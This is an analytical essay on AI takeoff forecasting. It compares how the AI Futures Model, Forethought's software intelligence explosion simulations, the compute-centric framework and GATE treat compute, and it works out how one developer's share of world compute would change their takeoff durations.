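Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed. The AI Futures Project says one advantage of its own model is that it can include a growing compute supply. Another is that the takeoff starts from conditions the same simulation produced, so the modellers don't have to choose a separate starting point.

Growing compute matters because software alone produces less acceleration in the new model than in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. In that forecast, each doubling of the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if better taste were the only source of progress after full automation.

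At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one alone, while at 1.2 they take 26 times as long. If the first doubling took two months, all ten would take about six months at 0.7 and more than four years at 1.2.

The group calls a simulation a taste-only singularity when the ratio is below 1, meaning that better taste alone makes each doubling faster. This happens in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as AI 2027. The lower median comes mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on a variety of other measures, which is indirect evidence of how quickly it gets better at choosing experiments.

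The new model gives less probability than AI 2027's to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The group attributes this mainly to compute growth, based on what it calls a shallow investigation. But more compute can explain only why very slow takeoffs became less likely. Very fast takeoffs became less likely because the new model's software assumptions are less explosive.

### Three years, more or less

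Eli Lifland reported the output of the model with his own settings, then adjusted it for things the model leaves out.

| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The median is therefore more than three years in the model and less than three in Lifland's view. Nearly all of his adjustment concerns takeoffs of one to three years. His main reason is that AI will also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. This automation would take longer to have an effect than automated software research, but he thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. In effect, his adjustment corrects for the model's compute projection, which can't respond to AI progress.

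He also expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips. He thinks mistakes in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast, but he gave the other considerations more weight.

Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. In the model's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when the AC arrives sooner, but he suspects the opposite could be true. If the AC arrives late, developers will have accumulated so many chips that takeoff could be extremely fast. On that view, a developer's compute at the start of takeoff matters as well as how fast that compute is growing.

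### Why some takeoffs stall

Faster coding helps less and less as the project runs short of chips for experiments. If half the time between an idea and a result is spent writing code and half running the experiment, instant coding would only double the pace of research. Better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, avoids this limit, which is why it drives most of the model's fast takeoffs.

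If taste improves too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, the explosion fizzles out, and the project can reach superintelligence only by getting more compute. The projection of compute growth matters most in these runs. If a project's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, it has 2.8 times as much after a one-year takeoff and about 170 times as much after a five-year one. If its compute only doubled each year, it would have 32 times as much after five years.

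### Revisions up to August 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, guessed that an AC would correspond to 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, but the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen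 values that supported its existing views.

Takeoff is also somewhat slower in the August version. In earlier versions, a software discovery improved the project's AI immediately. The model now simulates the training run needed to put a discovery into use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Training compute therefore affects takeoff speed more directly, and the AI Futures Project can use the new version to estimate how policies that restrict compute would slow AI development.

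Other changes pushed in the opposite direction. An unpublished evaluation of AI's research taste led Lifland to raise his median estimate of its rate of improvement by about a tenth. He also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4 times.

The compute projection stayed the same. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, noted that the group had not updated the model's inputs since December, although he had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. He also capped the length of takeoff at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations to represent the automation of chip production. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months to represent research steps that can't run in parallel. His range for takeoff from the AC to TED-AI thus depends partly on limits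 he chose by judgement.

### A speed-up at one laboratory

The largest revision came in November and was based mainly on evidence from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

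METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. A model of one project needs to separate these two causes, because a company that buys chips faster than before would progress faster even without help from AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 2^0.8. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August the group had put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

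A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress, and that the AI Futures Model implies about eight times faster. Anthropic's estimate was around 40 times. If chips limit research more tightly, it takes more AI labour to explain what METR found.

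The group then kept the existing model and its parameter distributions, but discarded every simulation that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for the SAR in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and most of the group's other methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

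After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected the SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters changed their estimates because of evidence about research speed, not a new projection of compute. The revision mainly affected when they expected the SAR to arrive, not how long they expected takeoff from the AC to superintelligence to last.

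The evidence is thin for such a large change. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Attributing 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration to AI gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. The filtered results also depend on a small set of simulations that the group had considered unlikely in August, and any fault in the model that made them unlikely remains.

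It is also unclear which skills the acceleration reflects, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. ronbodkin distinguishes predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, which AI can practise against measurable outcomes, from judging whether the result has practical value. If both skills improve as fast as taste does in the AI Futures Model, his version reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If judgement of practical value improves at a sixth of that rate, his version reaches TED-AI in February 2029, with the same compute projection.

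## The compute input in Forethought's software intelligence explosion papers

In the AI Futures Model, the leading project keeps adding chips during takeoff. Two papers from Forethought consider the case where the number of chips stays fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether progress would still accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how fast progress would become and how far it would go. Both start from ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which is AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers.

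### Why progress accelerates when r exceeds 1

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in which AIs write research papers. At first there is one AI, which writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is. If it takes six papers, two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half. When each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would slow progress before then.

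The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, so the pace stays constant. Above 1, the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and progress accelerates. The parameter corresponds to λ/β in the growth law, adjusted for the fixed supply of compute for experiments.

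"Doubling software" here means any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would, so smarter or faster AI counts as well as AI that needs less compute to run.

Suppose the first doubling after ASARA takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from hardware and software combined. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

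Those figures leave out the work researchers duplicate when they work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden account for this and for the limit fixed compute puts on experiments, which makes the acceleration much gentler. Under their middle assumptions, an r of 3 would make each doubling take 87% as long as the last.

### Where compute enters the simulation

Davidson and Houlden give software research two inputs, cognitive labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). Leaving out constants, they combine them as

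R = L^α · C^(1−α)

where α is the importance of labour relative to compute. Because AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to software efficiency, S. C never changes. Putting this into the growth law gives

g = constant · C^(λ(1−α)) · S^(λα−β)

Progress accelerates if r = λα/β is greater than 1. The middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. Since C is fixed, Davidson and Houlden absorb its term into the growth rate at the start of the run, so the simulation doesn't require a chip count.

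Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p = λα. The simulation lowers r by a fixed amount after every doubling until r reaches zero at the "effective limits", where no further software improvement is possible.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of AI researchers and estimates of specific gains |
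| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Algorithmic progress and numbers of researchers, with adjustments |
| Distance to effective limits | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | Comparison with human learning |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly judgement |

Davidson and Houlden treat the first three as the key parameters. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

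| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year results to about 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" means the recent yearly gain from hardware and software together, with half coming from each, so software alone must deliver six years of its own recent progress to count as three. These results describe how much progress happens in a fixed time, whereas a takeoff duration is how long a fixed amount of progress takes.

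### A run with middle values

In one run, Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. They count a year of overall progress as eight software doublings, four from software itself and four more to match the contribution of hardware. The middle value for the distance to the limits, 11 years of progress, is therefore 88 doublings.

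| Years of progress completed | Software doublings | Time since ASARA | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 months | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 3 | 24 | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 4 | 32 | 10.3 months | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 5 | 40 | 15 months | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 6 | 48 | 26 months | 0.55 | 79 days |

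This run fits about 4.4 years of progress into the first year, mostly because of the initial eightfold jump. Acceleration contributes little, since doubling times shorten by only about a quarter before r falls below 1, around five months in. The feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down too soon.

The nearest equivalent to a takeoff duration comes from a comparison with AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden estimate, in what they call a very rough calculation, that a superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of progress above ASARA. The run takes 26 months to get there, while AI 2027 takes eight months from a starting point they consider roughly similar. They guess that superintelligence in every field might be ten years of progress above ASARA. With middle values, the run would effectively never reach that level on software alone, because software would be too close to its limits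 by then. They give about a 20% chance that a software intelligence explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

Davidson and Houlden call fixed compute "obviously a conservative assumption". In the run above, this assumption matters much more in the third year than in the first few months, because by then software progress has slowed and a real developer would have had longer to install new chips.

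### Whose compute stays fixed

Eth and Davidson hold "hardware" constant without saying who owns it. They base their estimate of the AI workforce on the chips used in one training run. The chips that train a leading AI system today could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and within a few years many millions. They compare this with the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who do some kind of AI software research, though they add that most of those people don't work on the most advanced systems. The comparison is therefore between what one developer's chips could run and the number of researchers in the whole world.

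Davidson and Houlden use an input closer to a single firm's compute. In their scenario, one developer deploys ASARA internally, and "the compute used for AI R&D remains constant over time". They define ASARA as AI that can replace each of the company's researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's cognitive labour by 900.

They also give an amount of compute in a footnote, 10^21 FLOP per second. If the laboratory runs ASARA at that rate, the same as it used for training, it could run the equivalent of a million human researchers, enough to give a company with 1,000 researchers its 900-fold increase. That much compute would take about a million H100s at full speed, close to the 900,000 H100e that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025.

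The laboratory in the footnote therefore looks like a leading developer today, but its compute isn't an input to the simulation. The compute figure only supports an assumption that ASARA does as much useful work per FLOP as a human brain. The figure also leaves no chips for experiments, so a real laboratory would need more than a million H100s or a more efficient AI.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) covers who would control the chips in more detail. It distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from explosions that also need better chip designs or more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect the owner of "the largest stock of AI chips" to be able to run a faster software explosion than its rivals, provided it also starts with the best algorithms, and power could then end up with a single company. They don't estimate how large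 that stock would be or how much faster its owner would progress.

Chip ownership may also be the wrong measure, since OpenAI rents most of its chips. A software intelligence explosion depends on how many chips a developer can use for research and how long its contracts guarantee access to them.

World totals appear in that paper only as a growth rate. Davidson and colleagues use the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue to estimate that manufacturers need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. They note that the chips for the largest training runs could arrive sooner if those runs used a larger share of all chips.

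### The initial speed-up: evidence from laboratory staff

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, which are the most direct evidence for the initial speed-up. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine the 900-fold increase in labour at their companies. The researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could get more out of each experiment by designing it better and running it at a smaller scale.

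When asked directly, the five researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double the mean to 10 for software, because software accounts for only half of progress. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the mean was 14, or 28 for software. The same five people were answering much the same question, so the wording can move the software estimate from 10 to 28.

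The other estimates also concern work inside a laboratory:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviews, total speed-up | 10 |
| Interviews, separate sources added up | 28 |
| AI 2027's survey on working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of specific gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| A simple formula | 15 |

The formula uses the simulation's own middle values. Making researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies it by another 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of about 15. This is more a consistency check than independent evidence, since Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ and assume that α is 0.5.

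The remaining estimates are not fully independent of one another either. Two come from the same five interviews. Two more come from AI 2027, which also drew on a survey of five laboratory employees that appears to be the same set of interviews. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, below most of the estimates, because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

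That adjustment looks sensible, given that the AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Davidson and Houlden also model a variant in which AI's contribution rises gradually before full automation. They reach the same broad conclusion, that more than three years of progress in one year is probable and more than ten is unlikely.

### Returns to research: evidence from the whole field

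The evidence for r comes from field-wide data rather than data from a single laboratory. It starts with Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, where the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research input by counting everyone who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, wherever they worked. The resulting estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

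Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They consider these less relevant to the most advanced AI, partly because several of them don't use deep learning. After allowing for sources of progress missing from the data, they give a best guess for r of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

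Davidson and Houlden go from 1.4 to their middle value of 1.2 in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy discoveries at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

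Fixed hardware accounts for the drop from 4 to 1.7. For the part from 3 to 1.7, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's nine-month halving time with the slower 16-month one OpenAI found by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If past progress depended on trying ideas at ever larger scales, a developer would lose that source of discoveries once it stopped adding chips.

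Whether progress accelerates may depend on the first adjustment. Davidson and Houlden double r because they estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Carrying 1.7 through the remaining steps gives an r of about 1.0, which is the threshold for acceleration, and 2.5 gives about 1.5.

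The simulation therefore mixes evidence about individual laboratories with evidence about a whole field. The initial speed-up is what employees expect at their own companies, while r describes researchers around the world who publish their results and build on each other's work. Davidson and Houlden apply both to one developer, but they don't estimate how r would differ if that developer kept its results secret and relied only on its own AI researchers.

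An estimate of r from a single company's data could be higher or lower than one from the whole field's. In the vision data, efficiency doubled every nine months and cumulative research about every 13, which gives an r of 1.4. If a fast-growing company improved its software just as quickly while its own cumulative research doubled every six months, counting only its own staff would give an r of 0.67. But the company would also have learned from everyone else's research, so its true research input would have grown more slowly than its own staff's, and its true r would be higher than 0.67. The company's AI researchers would probably soon do far more work than all its rivals' human researchers, so it is unclear whether past data from the field or from a single company would be the better guide.

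### How far software could go

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the distance to the limits starts from a guess that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning. If a developer trains ASARA with 10^28 FLOP, ASARA learns about four OOMs less efficiently than a person does. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six OOMs. The estimate doesn't come from laboratory or field data on software progress.

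They then estimate how much better than a human brain software could become. The largest gain, of 10 to 100,000 times, comes from more training data, since people don't live long enough to learn as much as their brains could hold. Better data might multiply this by 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. With several smaller gains, the total is 4 to 14 OOMs. They lower the top of this range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which brings the overall estimate to 6 to 16 OOMs.

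One developer's compute affects this calculation slightly. The 10^28 FLOP is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest laboratory could use by the end of the decade. Davidson and colleagues use 10^29 FLOP instead, which leaves one more OOM of room between AI and human learning. That extra OOM is small compared with the ten-OOM range and has little effect on the first few months of an explosion.

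Davidson and Houlden acknowledge how much their model depends on guesswork, calling it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warning of "garbage in, garbage out", especially for the distance to the limits. The wide ranges reflect much of this uncertainty, but they can't correct for errors that the inputs share. For instance, if researchers at AI companies generally overestimate how much they could do with a fixed number of chips, most of the estimates of the initial speed-up are too high.

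### Would limited compute stop the acceleration?

The strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. AI might make better use of each chip for a while, but after that, adding more AI researchers won't help. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Davidson sets out this objection and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The precise version, from Epoch AI, uses a standard formula from economics:

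Y = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight w represents the importance of compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y cannot exceed w^(1/ρ), however much labour there is.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
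| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that a software explosion would stop at that value before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden set ρ to 0, so their simulation has no such limit. Their 60% and 20% figures therefore depend on compute never becoming a hard bottleneck, although the laboratory staff partly accounted for scarce compute when estimating the initial speed-up.

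Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Those cases involve adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Factories have no equivalent of learning from a smaller experiment. Industries also tend to find ways to use a plentiful input once they have had time to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

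Davidson also argues that the fixed input is chips, not experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, such as those using 1% of the laboratory's compute, and that their number can't grow. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

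That reply switches from one laboratory's compute to the world's. It is reasonable evidence about the field, since the whole field produced the progress, but weaker evidence about one developer, whose total compute may have grown as fast as its largest training runs. For example, OpenAI's final training runs took only a small part of its spending on research and training compute, leaving plenty for other large experiments.

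Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he argues, compute makes little difference until AI labour has grown by about five OOMs. But in his formula, the value of ρ already matters at the 900-fold increase that defines ASARA. With w at 0.5, progress becomes 30 times as fast when ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five OOMs in under a year.

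Training time is another possible bottleneck on fixed hardware. A new model takes months to train, but Eth and Davidson point out that a developer could use some of its software gains to shorten each run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Davidson and Houlden added a similar adjustment and found a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, compared with 56% without retraining.

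The experiment bottleneck also depends on w, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, raising w to 0.7 lowers the maximum speed-up from 32 to 6, while lowering w to 0.3 raises it to more than 400. The right value depends on how scarce chips are relative to researchers at a given developer. OpenAI's compute grew at least threefold in 2025. If its research staff grew more slowly and the two inputs are hard to substitute, labour became the scarcer input. OpenAI would then have a lower w and a higher maximum speed-up than a developer with the same staff and fewer chips.

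## Which takeoff durations change most when one firm's compute is put in

The five models differ in whose compute they use and in whether that compute grows during takeoff.

| Model | Whose compute | Where it enters | Does it grow? | Headline duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric framework | The world's | Largest training run, AI researchers, AI workers | Yes | About 3 years, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
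| GATE | The world's | A single training run, digital workers | Yes, with investment | None reported; roughly 10 years from 20% to 100% of all tasks |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | One company's | Milestone definitions, research speed-ups | No | About 1 year, from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model | One company's | Training, experiments, running AI | Yes, on a preset path | Over 3 years in the model, under 3 in Lifland's adjusted view, from automated coder to superintelligence |
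| Forethought's simulation | One company's, amount unstated | The starting speed of software progress | No | At least 3 years of progress in under 1 year (about 60% likely) |

Because the models use different start and end points, comparing their durations reveals little about which model is most sensitive. A better comparison is the percentage change in each duration when the developer has 6%, 12% or 20% of world compute. The recalculated durations below are new calculations from the published formulas. None of the modellers reported them, and they are rougher than results from rerunning the simulations would be.

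### How a share changes a duration

Take the growth law, g = c · R^λ · S^(−β), and hold the number of chips fixed. Suppose a modeller fitted c to the whole world's research input and now wants to know how fast one firm would progress on its own. If the firm has a constant share s of everything that goes into R, its growth rate at any given level of software is

g_firm = c · (s · R)^λ · S^(−β) = s^λ · g

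The firm therefore takes s^(−λ) times as long to get from any level of software to any other, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. With s = 0.12 and λ = 0.5, a takeoff lasts 2.9 years instead of one.

| Developer's share | Times longer, λ = 0.3 | Times longer, λ = 0.5 | Times longer, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 12% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

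These multipliers apply only if c stays the same. If the firm's software has improved as fast as the world's, refitting c to the firm's own input raises it by a factor of s^(−λ). The share then cancels, and the takeoff again lasts one year.

To test whether using one firm's compute changes the duration in a takeoff model, one can multiply all research input, including in the historical data, by the firm's share (0.12) and refit the constants to the same observed progress. The duration doesn't change in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, because the growth rates at the start of the run determine all the constants. It can change in a model that contains a fixed number of FLOP, such as the training compute that AI needs to do every task, or a cap that takes effect only after the historical data end. It also changes if the firm's share during takeoff differs from its share during the years used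 for fitting.

Refitting shows only what happens when a modeller describes the same firm with a different compute figure. To estimate how a firm with fewer chips would do, the right multiplier is again s^(−λ), where s is the smaller firm's compute divided by that of the firm the model describes.

Hardware growth weakens the effect. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as world compute recently did, a 12% share lengthens a one-year takeoff to 2.1 years instead of 2.9, because the firm has more chips in the second year than in the first.

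*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a forecast that depends on the growth rate of compute but not its level. It uses OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's projections. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. A world total that grew at the same rate as OpenAI's compute would give the same forecast.

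### The compute-centric framework: a lower ceiling for training

Davidson expects the largest training run to use up to about 10% of world compute. One firm already carries out the largest run, so putting in a single firm's compute lowers the run's maximum size but doesn't change its starting size. Suppose the firm has 12% of world compute and uses 40% of its own compute for one run, the fraction that AI 2027 assumed for all of a leading company's training in 2025. The run would then use 4.8% of world compute.

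The difference between 10% and 4.8% is about 0.3 OOMs. Better software, better chips and higher world spending have to make up for it. In Davidson's simplest calculation, they together contribute about 0.4 OOMs a year, so the difference adds 0.8 years.

| Developer's share | Ceiling for the largest run | Room lost | Takeoff with a 4-OOM gap | Takeoff with a 2-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10% | None | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
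| 20% | 8% | 0.1 OOMs | 7.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 12% | 4.8% | 0.3 OOMs | 8.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 6% | 2.4% | 0.6 OOMs | 9.0 years | 4.0 years |

At 12%, the extra 0.8 years lengthens the takeoff by roughly 10% if the gap is four OOMs and by about 30% if it is two. The 40% may be too generous. OpenAI's final training run in 2025 probably used well under 1% of world compute, and a firm that never raised that fraction would lose the whole OOM of room. Its takeoff would last ten years with a four-OOM gap and five with a two-OOM gap.

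In the simulation behind the three-year headline, AI speeds up the research, and the median takeoff crosses 3.3 OOMs in 2.9 years, an average of 1.1 OOMs a year. A firm with 12% of world compute would have to make up 0.3 OOMs, which would take about 0.3 years at that average speed and 0.8 years at the unaided speed. Its takeoff would therefore last 3.2 to 3.7 years, compared with 3.4 to 4.4 years for a firm with a 6% share and 3.0 to 3.1 years for one with a 20% share.

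### The compute-centric framework: research that nobody shares

Davidson also pools software research across every firm. The largest possible error from this arises if nothing done elsewhere ever reaches the firm.

In Davidson's forecast, 25% annual growth in the world's cumulative research spending makes software grow by 31% a year. If a firm starts with everything the world knows but does only 12% of the new research, its cumulative research grows by 3% in the first year and its software by about 4%. These figures assume that AI has not yet automated any of the work.

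The firm's growth rate picks up later because its own work becomes a larger part of its knowledge, but the overall slowdown is still large. When the lower training ceiling is included, the 7.5-year takeoff lasts 10.6 years and the 2.5-year takeoff lasts 4.5 years.

No real developer is this isolated. If half the research done elsewhere reached the firm, it would benefit from 56% of all new research, and its software would initially grow by about 17% a year. Refitting the model to the firm's past progress would remove the error altogether, as long as ideas kept arriving at the same rate.

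Putting in one firm's compute changes the framework's estimate of the time from human-professional-level AI to superintelligence most, more than it changes the headline estimate. Davidson guesses that this step would take less than a year, because AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Software drives most of that progress, so the s^(−λ) rule applies almost in full. At the simulation's default λ of 0.7, an isolated firm with 12% of the world's research input could take 4.4 times as long, which would raise the upper limit from one year to about four and a half. That difference matters to anyone planning how rivals or governments might respond.

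### GATE: a later takeoff of the same length

In GATE, it makes sense to use a single firm's compute for training but not for running AI across the economy. A user who cut all the compute in GATE to 12% would undercount the world's digital workers about eightfold.

If only training compute falls to 12%, the training run is 0.9 OOMs smaller at every date, and refitting doesn't cancel this loss. If effective compute grows by about 0.65 OOMs a year, AI reaches both 20% and 100% of tasks about 1.4 years later, so the time between them stays at roughly ten years.

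Replacing world compute with one firm's share delays human-level AI by 1.9 years if the share is 6% and by 1.1 years if it is 20%. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median parameters, so a 12% share would move that date to about 2035.

Isolation also matters less in GATE than in Davidson's framework, because λ is only 0.14. A firm with 12% of the world's research budget would still improve its software at 74% of the world's rate. In the rough calculation that gives an eight-year transition, the slower progress adds ten months, or 10%. The increase is 8% for a 20% share and 13% for a 6% share. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that GATE's default also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, compared with 10^12 times in Davidson's model. Software can therefore supply at most four of the 5.3 OOMs between 20% and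 100% automation.

GATE's starting stock of compute is so low that replacing it with OpenAI's actual 1.74 million H100e would raise the input more than fivefold. This would bring automation forward by about a year, even if the user made the change to get a more cautious forecast.

All of these figures assume steady growth, but GATE's planner would invest differently if it had less compute. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts and considers the model most useful for qualitative patterns, so a 10% change in its takeoff duration is too small to rely on.

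### Forethought: everything depends on the initial speed-up

The constants in Davidson and Houlden's simulation already include the developer's compute, so a different share can change the results only by changing the initial speed-up.

If the speed-up falls from 8 to 4, the first doubling of software takes 23 days instead of 11, and every later doubling also takes twice as long. In the run with middle values, six years of progress would take 52 months instead of 26. The first year after full automation would bring about 2.4 years of progress instead of 4.4, which is short of the three-year headline.

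Davidson and Houlden report probabilities for both four and twelve months, which can also be used to estimate what would happen if the initial speed-up fell to a third. A developer moving at a third of the speed gets as far in twelve months as the original one gets in four, so the original's four-month probabilities apply to the slower developer's full year. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year would fall from 57% to 41%, which is less likely than not but still not remote, and the chance of at least ten years would fall from 18% to 12%.

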